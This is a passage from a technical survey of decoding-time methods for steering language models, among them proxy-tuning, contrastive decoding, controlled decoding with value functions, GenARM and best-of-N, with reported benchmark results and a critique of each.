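
The expert on its own was hardly less toxic than plain GPT-2, so nearly all of the improvement came from the contrast. The anti-expert-only version uses the base model as the expert, so it needs no examples of good text, but its output is less fluent and less varied. DExperts matched GeDi with only about 650 toxic comments and roughly three minutes of tuning on one GPU.

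Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than more toxic. But they compared single continuations of harmless prompts, and most of those continuations would not have been toxic anyway, while the classifier's figure uses the most toxic of 25 continuations.

### Strong minus weak

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, dropped the fine-tuning altogether. Their method subtracts a small model's prediction from a large model's:

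score = log p(token, large model) − log p(token, small model)

The method considers only tokens whose probability under the large model is above a cutoff, which Mu and colleagues later borrowed for classifier-free guidance. Beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the best, then searches for the text with the highest total score. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Small as a typical pair.

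The formula has no separate base term, so the highest-scoring token is the plausible one whose probability rises most from the small model to the large one. The method aims to improve prose in general, and the subtraction helps to the extent that the small model makes the same mistakes as the large one, but more often. Wang and colleagues describe both this method and DExperts with a single formula in which the desired model also serves as the base.

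### Imitating fine-tuning

Two groups then used the difference to imitate instruction tuning as a whole. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) calls the method emulated fine-tuning. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls it proxy-tuning. Liu was also first author on DExperts. As in the Canberra example, both methods subtract a small untuned model from its tuned version and add the difference to a large untuned model at s = 1.

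Mitchell and colleagues justify this by noting that a tuned model's probability for any response equals the untuned model's probability multiplied by the ratio of the tuned probability to the untuned one. The logarithm of that ratio is an implicit reward that measures how strongly tuning favoured the response. KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which trains for high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a solution of the same form: the starting model's probabilities multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Emulated fine-tuning takes the reward from the small pair and applies it to a larger starting model. As in classifier-free guidance, the result is an approximation because the probabilities are rescaled at every token. Autoregressive reward models, covered in the next section, learn a token-by-token reward directly.

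Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Meta's Llama 2 models. They steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter model with the chat and untuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with the 70-billion-parameter chat model. The last column shows the share of the gain from direct tuning that proxy-tuning recovered.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Share recovered |
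|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm: following instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM: arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen: toxic responses (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA: multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA: written answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Liu and colleagues report recovering an average of 88% of the gain (the shares in the table average 87%), and 91% for the 13B model. These figures are less impressive than they look because they are measured from a model that barely responds to instructions. By the same measure, using the 7B chat model alone would recover about 76% of the gain. A developer who already has that small model would want to know how much the large one adds, which on arithmetic was 9 points, less than a third of the 28.8-point gap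 between the two chat models.

On the written answers, the proxy-tuned model beat the directly tuned one because it was truthful more often, 92.3% of the time against 85.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights alone may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. But on the multiple-choice version of the same test, the proxy-tuned model scored 9 points lower than the directly tuned one.

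Mitchell and colleagues used a harder baseline, the small tuned model. Emulated fine-tuning recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between that model and the large tuned one. This figure averages results for the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with large base models of 65 to 180 billion parameters and 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Helpfulness improved less. They also tried the reverse, adding the difference between a large tuned and a large untuned model to a small untuned one, which mostly improved helpfulness. Their explanation is that a model gets its facts mainly from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, while fine-tuning mainly teaches it to do what the user asked.

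GPT-4 did the scoring, which leaves some doubt about the factual results. In a check of 100 answers, GPT-4 and crowd workers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. Mitchell and colleagues then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so the crowd workers may have been less accurate than GPT-4.

Separating the reward from the base model also lets a developer mix rewards. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless. They could then shift the balance between these goals during sampling by weighting each tuned model's difference from the 7B base model. Applying the mixture to the 70B base model gave a better trade-off than applying it to the 7B one.

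### Where the transfer falls short

Proxy-tuning failed most clearly on code. Liu and colleagues used Code Llama 7B Python, a version of Llama 2 extensively trained further on code, as the small tuned model. They counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed its tests.

| Model | HumanEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B untuned | 33.7 | 26.2 |
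| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B untuned | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

At 70B, the proxy recovered only about 30% of the gain from direct training, and in three of the four comparisons it did worse than the 7B code model alone. The same sum can be regrouped as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. That difference reflects what general pre-training adds at a larger scale. Liu and colleagues suspect that this helps little when a model has already specialised in code, which would explain the poor results.

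Mathematics results were better when the small model had been trained on the task. Liu and colleagues tuned the 7B model on 7,500 worked solutions from the GSM training set. It scored 40.6% by itself, and steering the 70B model with it gave 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for a 70B model tuned directly on the same solutions. Steering therefore recovered 76% of direct tuning's gain over the untuned 70B model, and about half of its gain over the small tuned model. On TriviaQA, where the questions mostly require recall, steering recovered 98% of the gain over the untuned model.

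More than 99.7% of the steered model's solutions put four hash signs before the answer, a convention that only the small model had learned. Liu and colleagues also looked at which tokens in the arithmetic changed most, this time using the general chat pair on the 13B model. Steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where it only gives the result. The difference between two small models can therefore help a larger model lay out its reasoning, but the arithmetic and code scores show that it misses much of the benefit of training the large model directly. Llama 2 dates from 2023, before developers commonly used reinforcement learning to train models on long chains of thought, so these results don't show how well that kind of reasoning transfers.

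### Adjusting a model that is already tuned

Subtraction is also useful when the tuned and untuned models are the same size. Developers who train with a KL penalty have to choose its weight, β. If β is too high the model hardly changes, and if it is too low the model exploits flaws in the reward and its writing suffers. Finding a good value usually takes several training runs. A different Liu and his co-authors found a way to do most of this search after a single run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, combine the logits as

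untuned + s × (tuned − untuned)

At s = 0 the combination is the untuned model, which here has had supervised fine-tuning but no training on preferences, and at s = 1 it is the tuned model. If training reached its exact optimum, the combination over whole responses would equal a model trained with penalty β/s, so s = 2 corresponds to half the penalty. This is because changing β only changes the power to which the optimum raises the same ratio. The rule is again only approximate when applied one token at a time.

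Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a 7B chat model, Zephyr, and a request for help making a fake credit card. At s = 0 the model gives instructions. At s = 1/6 it first says that it doesn't condone crime, then offers a general overview. At s = 1 it advises against the idea, and at s = 10 it gives a warning with run-together words and broken grammar. Liu and colleagues report that the combined model behaves much like one retrained with the corresponding penalty. Since running two models doubles the time and memory, they suggest using the method to find a promising β and then retraining once at that value.

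*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops the base term, because a model trained with a KL penalty keeps some of its old habits even if training succeeds completely. Suppose the untuned model makes a curt answer 20 times as probable as a thorough one, and preference training shifts the odds by a factor of 5 towards the thorough answer. The tuned model still makes the curt answer four times as probable. The method uses only the factor of 5. At each step, it considers the tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the tuned model's most probable token, and picks the one whose probability DPO training increased by the largest ratio. This is contrastive decoding with the model's earlier version as the weak model. Using a smaller chat model instead worked much less well.

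Because the method starts from a tuned model, it can recover more than 100% of the gain from tuning. The table gives average scores from reward models. The first three columns show results from choosing the most probable or highest-scoring token at each step. The scales differ from row to row.

| Model and preference data | Before DPO | After DPO | Alignment-Aware Decoding | Its gain as a multiple of DPO's |
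|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, a tenth of Skywork | 13.25 | 13.64 | 19.27 | 15 |
| Llama 8B, a tenth of Nectar | 1.17 | 2.12 | 3.70 | 2.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B, a large mixture | 1.51 | 3.27 | 3.84 | 1.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B, a large mixture | 5.02 | 6.87 | 7.22 | 1.2 |

The multiples for Llama are so large mainly because light training on little data had changed the model's ordinary output only slightly. The OLMo developers had trained their models more thoroughly, so the OLMo results are a better guide to what the method adds to a finished model.

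Berdoz and colleagues also compared their method with a same-size form of emulated fine-tuning, which is essentially decoding-time realignment. Their method usually won, but when DPO training updated all of the weights instead of a small added set, emulated fine-tuning scored higher in 3 of 12 comparisons. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to PPO's training against an external reward model, which does not preserve the probability gap their method depends on.

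Alignment-Aware Decoding did less well with human raters than with reward models. In 502 pairwise judgements spread over four rival methods, raters preferred it to ordinary DPO output 58.7% of the time. If the judgements were spread evenly, only about 125 compared it with DPO, giving a margin of error of nearly 9 points.

### What the subtraction assumes

The models must share a vocabulary, because the formula adds their logits token by token. If one model stores "Canberra" as a single token and another as "Can" and "berra", the second has no logit for "Canberra" to add to the first's. The models need not come from the same family, though. Liu and colleagues point out in the proxy-tuning paper that companies often publish a model's vocabulary while keeping its weights private. An outsider could build a small pair of models that use that vocabulary.

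They avoided the problem in a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by using multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the letters A to D mattered. Steering with a Llama 2 7B pair raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Even this small gain came under favourable conditions, since they had updated one of the pair on articles retrieved for the test questions.

The difference between the small models must also be a suitable correction for the large one, because the formula cannot distinguish a useful change from a small model's error. In the Canberra example, tuning happened to raise the probabilities of both cities by the same factor. If tuning had instead reinforced the small model's mistake, the tuned version might have given "Sydney" 0.90, "Canberra" 0.06 and "What" 0.04. The ratios would then be 3 for Sydney and 0.6 for Canberra, and the combination would answer "Sydney" 58% of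 the time, although the large model alone favoured Canberra three to one.

Rare tokens can also produce enormous ratios, as they do in classifier-free guidance. Mitchell and colleagues switched off the large model's adjustment for tokens outside the small tuned model's top 95% of probability, which lowered factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt. A stricter limit of 90% raised errors to 0.352, so their evidence for this remedy is weak. As a precaution, DExperts discards the base model's improbable tokens before adding the difference.

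*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes proxy-tuning and decoding-time realignment among methods that need no training. The large model needs no further training when it is used, but both methods rely on another model that has been fine-tuned. For proxy-tuning, Liu and colleagues used a 7B chat model that Meta had already put through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Proxy-tuning reduces the training needed because the tuned model is smaller and can be reused. The same 7B pair steered both the 13B and the 70B model. Decoding-time realignment and Alignment-Aware Decoding lack this advantage because they require a full-size tuned model.

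## Scoring unfinished text: controlled decoding with a value function

The methods so far steer generation using the contrast between two prompts or two models. If a developer has a reward model, controlled decoding can steer more directly by using its scores. It aims for the same distribution over responses that reinforcement learning approaches by changing the model's weights.

### The distribution that training aims for

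KL-regularised reinforcement learning adjusts a model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is a whole response drawn from π, r(x, y) is its reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without the penalty, the best possible model would produce only the highest-scoring response. With the penalty, the best possible model is the tilted distribution:

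π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(λ × r(x, y)) / Z(x), with λ = 1/β

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the reference model can give only three responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Tilted, λ = 1 | Tilted, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
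| Correct | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Correct and clear | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

At β = 1, the reference model scores 0.50 on the objective, which is its average reward, because its penalty is zero. A model that always gave the clear answer would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The tilted distribution for λ = 1 has an average reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of about 0.77.

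No other distribution can do better. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging it gives the reward as β × (log π* − log π_ref + log Z). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

### Training as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(λ × reward) as the evidence. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then at λ = 1 the tilted distribution is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At other values of λ, it has the same form as the target of classifier guidance, with λ in place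 of the guidance strength γ.

On this reading, a developer first chooses a target distribution, the posterior, and then looks for a way to sample from it. Reinforcement learning searches for weights whose output distribution is as close as possible to the posterior, a technique known as variational inference. Decoding-time methods keep the original weights and try to sample from the posterior directly. The simplest is rejection sampling. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the target distribution excludes responses that contain swear words and keeps the rest in their original proportions. A developer can sample from it exactly by discarding every response that contains a swear word and drawing again. But if only one response in 1,000 meets the requirement, this takes 1,000 attempts on average.

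Korbak and colleagues point out that defining a target and approximating it can fail separately. A faulty reward defines a bad target, which harms both training and sampling. Even when the target is good, the approximation can be poor, and training and sampling can differ in how well they approximate it.

They also argue that the KL penalty matters more to successful training than maximising reward does. Maximising even a perfect reward alone makes a model collapse onto a few responses. Another fine-tuning method, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They concede that their account does not yet explain some regularities in training, such as why reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

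### From finished responses to the next token

A language model generates one token at a time, but a reward model scores finished responses. To find the exact probability of the next token under the tilted distribution, a sampler would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that continue from that token. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and only ten are left to write, there are about 10^47 possible continuations.

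A value function, or prefix scorer, replaces this sum with a prediction. It takes unfinished text and estimates the reward that the finished text will receive if the reference model writes the rest. Suppose the reward is 1 for a positive restaurant review and 0 for any other, and the text so far is "The soup was". The value of each possible next token is the chance that the review will be positive if that token comes next. The token "not" has a middling value because the review could continue with "not warm" or "not bad at all".

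| Next token | Reference model | Value | Steered by FUDGE | Steered by Controlled Decoding, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| cold | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Yang and Klein's FUDGE multiplies each possible next token's probability by the predicted chance that the finished text will be a positive review if that token is chosen, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If these predictions were perfect, the finished texts would follow the reference model's distribution over positive reviews, by Bayes' rule.

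The predictor learns from labeled finished texts. Yang and Klein cut each text after every token and give each fragment the label of the finished text. The fragment "The soup was not" therefore appears with both labels, and the network learns how often each occurs. FUDGE predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, whereas earlier reweighting methods assessed whether the text so far already had it.

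A test on poetry shows the difference. GPT-2 Medium had to write the second line of 154 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. Each line had to have the right rhythm, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each requirement on 10 million passages generated by GPT-2, and added the logarithms of the three predicted probabilities to the model's own log-probabilities. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have fitted the sentence after the seventh syllable, but the steered model wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

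FUDGE satisfied all three requirements in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on similar data and none for PPLM or the unsteered model. Its text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 70.9 versus 55.8 for the fine-tuned model and 44.3 for the unsteered model. The requirements were also narrow, since a program checked them and only 45% of Shakespeare's lines passed.

### Controlled Decoding

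Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended the approach to any numerical reward and connected it to reinforcement learning. Their objective applies to each token. It multiplies the expected gain in value by λ, then subtracts the KL divergence between the steered and original probabilities of the next token. The best choice is

π(token) ∝ π_ref(token) × exp(λ × V(text so far + token))

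where V is the value function. The formula resembles the tilted distribution, with the predicted reward in place of the actual one, but as with classifier-free guidance, applying it token by token only approximates the target for whole responses. In the soup example, steering at λ = 2 raises the expected value from 0.61 to 0.76.

Mudgal and colleagues trained value functions in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, follows Yang and Klein in using the reward of the finished response as the target for each of its fragments. For "The soup was", the target is 1 for some sampled responses and 0 for others, averaging 0.61.

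The second, CD-Q, uses a Bellman update, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. The value before a token must equal the average value after it, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. In the example, that average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61. CD-Q trains the network to match this average at every unfinished point and the actual reward only at the end, so information about the reward spreads backwards from the last token to earlier ones. This target is less noisy than a single outcome because it covers every possible next token, but it contains the network's own estimates, which may be wrong, especially early in training. CD-Q can train on existing responses from any source, while CD-FUDGE works best on responses generated by the reference model.

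### Choosing tokens or blocks

A value function can also score longer pieces of text. In the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, the reference model generates K possible continuations of M tokens each, and the sampler keeps the one with the highest value and repeats. The reference model's probabilities stay unchanged within each block. If each block were as long as the whole response, this would be best-of-N, which draws N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

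Mudgal and colleagues tested both versions on PaLM 2-XXS, a very small Google model, and built the value functions from the same model. They compared the two versions with best-of-N and with three fine-tuning methods, PPO, DPO and IPO (a relative of DPO with a different safeguard against overfitting). Since every method can gain reward by moving further from the reference model, they compared results at equal KL divergence. For best-of-N and the blockwise methods they used an upper bound on the divergence, so the comparison, if anything, understates how well these methods perform.

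The first experiment used response length as the reward, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect the results. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 matched the length and KL divergence of best-of-50 while generating about an eighth as much text. It can also show the user each block as soon as that block is chosen, while best-of-N must first finish all its responses. At the same KL divergence, tokenwise control produced longer responses than PPO, DPO or IPO. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse than blockwise CD-Q, probably because its length predictions were noisier.

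Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's published dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. Tokenwise control offered little improvement over the other methods. Blockwise control did much better than PPO and IPO, but no version of controlled decoding matched best-of-N. Blockwise CD-Q also beat IPO on summaries of Reddit posts, but again fell short of best-of-N.

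The low accuracy of the value functions helps to explain these results. On unseen pairs of finished responses, the reward model matched the human preference 71% of the time and the value functions only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Finished responses should be the easy case for a value function, since there is nothing left to predict. Best-of-N ranks finished responses with the more accurate reward model, so it never has to score a fragment. The value functions did no better on the pairs in the training set, so they had not just memorised their examples. Mudgal and colleagues blame the low accuracy on noise in the training data and suggest value-learning methods that handle noisy rewards better.

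Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, and the longest blocks tested were 32 tokens. Two continuations that differ in a single token probably have similar values, so an inaccurate value function can easily rank them in the wrong order. Longer blocks tend to differ more in value, which makes them easier to rank correctly.

Controlled Decoding can also start from a fine-tuned model. When Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise CD-Q to a model already trained with DPO, K = 8 gave about the same result as K = 32 on the original model. With four candidates each, blockwise CD-Q and best-of-N did equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness when applied to the DPO model. On length, where the value function was accurate, blockwise CD-Q on the original model beat DPO with best-of-N at 4, 8 and 16 candidates, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

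### Using an ordinary reward model on fragments

Training a value function takes additional work, so Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, tried to do without one. At each step, ARGS takes the 10 most probable next tokens, appends each to the text so far and gives the result to an ordinary reward model:

score = language model's score for the token + w × reward of the text so far with that token added

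ARGS then picks the highest-scoring token or samples according to the scores. Khanov and colleagues tested it with a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons.

The percentage gain in reward is hard to interpret. The same reward model steered the text and scored it, which favours ARGS. Reward models also learn only from differences between scores, so adding a constant to every reward would leave the model equally good but change the percentage. GPT-4's ratings are better evidence, but they compared ARGS with greedy decoding, a weak baseline that tended to produce repetitive text. As the weight w increased, reward rose up to a point and then fell, and the text became less coherent.

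Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, found a flaw in the principle. Reward models learn from pairs of finished responses, and their training loss doesn't constrain the scores of fragments. In an extreme case, a model could give 0 to every fragment and the right score to every finished response. It would meet its training criterion perfectly, but ARGS could not use it to guide generation until the last token.

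This proves only that the scores of fragments can be arbitrary. A trained network usually generalizes somewhat from finished text to similar unfinished text, and ARGS outperformed ordinary sampling in some of Rashid and colleagues' own experiments. In English-to-German translation, however, ARGS lowered the average score for overlap with reference translations from 31.7 to 29.4, while the remedy described next raised the score to 33.2. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so the translation results alone are weak evidence.

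PARGS trains the reward model on fragments as well as complete responses. It cuts the preferred and rejected responses at the same length and assumes that the preferred response also has the better fragment. Suppose one answer begins "The sky is blue because air scatters" and the other "The sky is blue because it reflects". The first five words are the same, so the scores can differ only from the sixth word on. Some labels are wrong, because the preferred response sometimes has the worse beginning. With enough data, though, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that the first belongs to the preferred response.

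Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on summarization with GPT-2 Large, dialogue with Llama 2 7B and general instruction following with Zephyr 7B. The table shows average rewards over 100 samples, scored by a separate reward model. The reward scales differ between columns. Best-of-N uses 10 candidates.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
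| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-N | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

Training on fragments clearly helped with summaries, where PARGS almost equalled PPO. In dialogue, PARGS's advantage over ARGS was smaller than the standard error of either figure. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to DPO in only 27% of dialogue comparisons, with another 14% tied. On general instructions, PARGS won 65% of comparisons with DPO, but DPO had lowered the reward below that of ordinary sampling, so DPO was probably poorly trained. Best-of-N had by far the highest rewards on dialogue and instructions, but for the Llama model, best-of-10 multiplied the computation by ten, while PARGS added 47%.

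The comparison is less informative about Controlled Decoding because Rashid and colleagues tested only the CD-FUDGE version, not blockwise CD-Q, which gave Mudgal and colleagues their best results.

The two groups also disagree about moving a scorer from one language model to another. PARGS learns from a fixed set of preferences, so its reward model does not depend on the model it steers. Rashid and colleagues say that a value function learned from one model's samples needs retraining for each new model. The definition of a value function supports them, since a better model might recover from an unpromising opening when a worse one could not. However, Mudgal and colleagues moved CD-Q's value functions from PaLM 2-XXS to two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, and the results still matched best-of-N. All these models belong to one family, so the test does not show how well a value function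 would transfer to a model from another developer.

### A reward for each token

PARGS still has to run its reward model on every candidate token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoided this by giving the reward model the structure of a language model. Their autoregressive reward model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the reward of a response is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

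r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Training uses ordinary pairs of finished responses and raises the total for the preferred response above the total for the rejected one. Because the total is a sum over tokens, training also determines a score for each token. Xu and colleagues show a model trained for harmlessness that gives high scores to "respect" and "kind" in a piece of advice about disagreements, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". To generate text, GenARM samples from

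π_ref(token) × π_r(token)^λ

rescaled to add up to 1. One forward pass of each model is enough for the whole vocabulary. The formula is the logit arithmetic of the previous section without an undesired model to subtract.

Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-probability does not limit what it can express about finished responses. Any reward function becomes a log-probability if one subtracts, for each prompt, the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all responses. Subtracting the same amount from every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences between them nor the tilted distribution.

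Without the subtraction, some of GenARM's effect may come from making likely tokens even likelier rather than from the preferences it has learned. Xu and colleagues start the reward model from a fine-tuned language model, often the same one they steer. If the two started out the same and training changed nothing, π_r would equal π_ref, and at λ = 1 the formula would square every probability, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.5.

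Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with DPO on 300 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both used the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and preference data, and responses had at most 128 tokens. The table also includes two methods that use ordinary reward models with more computation. Transfer-Q extends each of 10 candidate tokens by 20 tokens before scoring it, and CARDS repeatedly samples short segments until it accepts one.

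| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Time for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 7.7 s |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 130.5 s |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 87.1 s |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 7.3 s |

GenARM's 2.9-point lead over DPO is too small to mean much with 300 prompts, but the result supports Xu and colleagues' claim that it matches DPO in this setting. The other three methods clearly lost to DPO, and two of them took more than ten times as long as GenARM.

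A 7B reward model can also steer a larger language model. In tests on the Tulu 2 family of open models, GenARM outperformed DPO on the 7B model and nearly matched it on the 13B model. On the 70B model, it recovered more than 70% of the gain from training that model with DPO. ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses grew longer.

GenARM also beat best-of-16 at all three sizes, unlike the tokenwise methods in most of the other experiments. This may be because best-of-N can only choose among responses the reference model already writes, while GenARM can make unlikely tokens likely at every step. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they left mathematics and programming to later work.

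### Mixing several goals

A user may care about several qualities at once, and different users may weigh them differently. As with emulated fine-tuning, a developer can train one scorer for each goal and add their outputs with any weights. FUDGE did this for the three requirements of a couplet. Adding the logarithms of the three scorers' probabilities is strictly correct only if the requirements are independent, as Yang and Klein assumed.

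Steering PaLM 2-XXS towards helpfulness and harmlessness also made its responses longer. To correct this, Mudgal and colleagues added the value function for length, with a negative weight, to the one for helpfulness and harmlessness. This kept responses at their original length but lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness, so part of the earlier improvement had depended on the extra length.

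To balance two goals, GenARM multiplies the reference model's probabilities by those of two reward models, each raised to its own power. Xu and colleagues asked models how to post tweets that appear to come from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one trained only for harmlessness refused and offered no alternative. GenARM, with the two reward models weighted equally, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

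Xu and colleagues also varied the weights on the two reward models guiding Alpaca-7B and had GPT-4 judge both qualities. GenARM gave better trade-offs than averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models, and about the same trade-offs as reinforcement learning with a separate training run for each weighting. Two 7B reward models could steer Alpaca-65B in the same way, although the researchers lacked the resources to train the large model for comparison.

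Running a separate reward model for each goal takes more compute as the number of goals grows. *PARM* (2025) instead uses a single autoregressive reward model that adjusts to the chosen goals. According to *UniARM* (2026), PARM blends groups of the reward model's parameters using the weight the user gives each goal, whereas GenARM blends the outputs of separate models.

### Learning from steered text

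The predictions of a value function trained only on the reference model's responses may be least reliable where steering has the most effect. Successful steering leads to text that the reference model would rarely write, so the value function's training data contains few examples of it.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by retraining the value function on steered text. Its method, Iterative Value Refinement, first draws four responses to each prompt from the reference model, scores them and trains a value function on all their fragments. It then steers the model with that value function, collects the new responses with their rewards, and trains the value function again. After this second round, the value function predicts the reward the text will receive if the steered model finishes it, whereas Mudgal and colleagues' version predicts the reward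 if the unsteered model finishes it.

Liu and colleagues used two rounds in their experiments. For summaries, a value function with 1 billion parameters steered a Llama model with 3 billion. In preliminary tests, steering a block at a time gave a better balance of quality and speed than steering every token, in line with the PaLM 2 results. Their search version keeps several partial responses at once. When it keeps four, it generates four continuations of each and selects the best four of the 16.

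Iterative Value Refinement achieved higher rewards than the earlier decoding-time methods it was compared with on summaries, dialogue and general instructions. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred its responses to the unsteered model's 77.52% of the time. The unsteered model is a weaker baseline than the DPO model GenARM was compared with, so this figure does not show that Iterative Value Refinement would also match fine-tuning.

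## Picking the best of several candidates, and what happens when the reward is wrong

Mudgal and colleagues' value functions were too inaccurate to match best-of-N on helpfulness. Best-of-N is also easier to apply because it needs only samples and a reward model, so it works even when a company keeps its model's token probabilities private.

### How best-of-N works

The reference model writes the N responses independently of one another, and a response wins if it is among them and none of the others scores higher. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact probability as

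F^N − G^N

where F is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than this response, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. In the earlier example about why the sky is blue, the vague answer wins with N = 4 only if all four samples are vague, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 0.13. The clear answer wins unless all four samples miss it, so its probability is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34.

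| Response | Reward | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Correct and clear | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The KL divergence from the reference model is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 for N = 4, and 3.91 − 0.98 = 2.93 for N = 50. To derive the formula, suppose that no response is likely enough to turn up twice, and rank all possible responses by score from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The best of N samples falls at rank u with density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, or log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/N.

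Many earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because the true divergence is smaller when responses repeat. In the sky example, the true values are 0.52 for N = 4 and 2.26 for N = 50. The divergence there can never exceed 2.30, its value for a model that always gives the clear answer, but the formula keeps growing with N. Long responses seldom repeat, so the formula is usually close for them. Each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3 to the formula's value, so moving further from the reference model soon requires many more candidates.

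### A strong baseline with a ceiling

In the sky example, best-of-4 has an average reward of 1.21. The tilted distribution has an average reward of 1.26, the highest possible at the same KL divergence.

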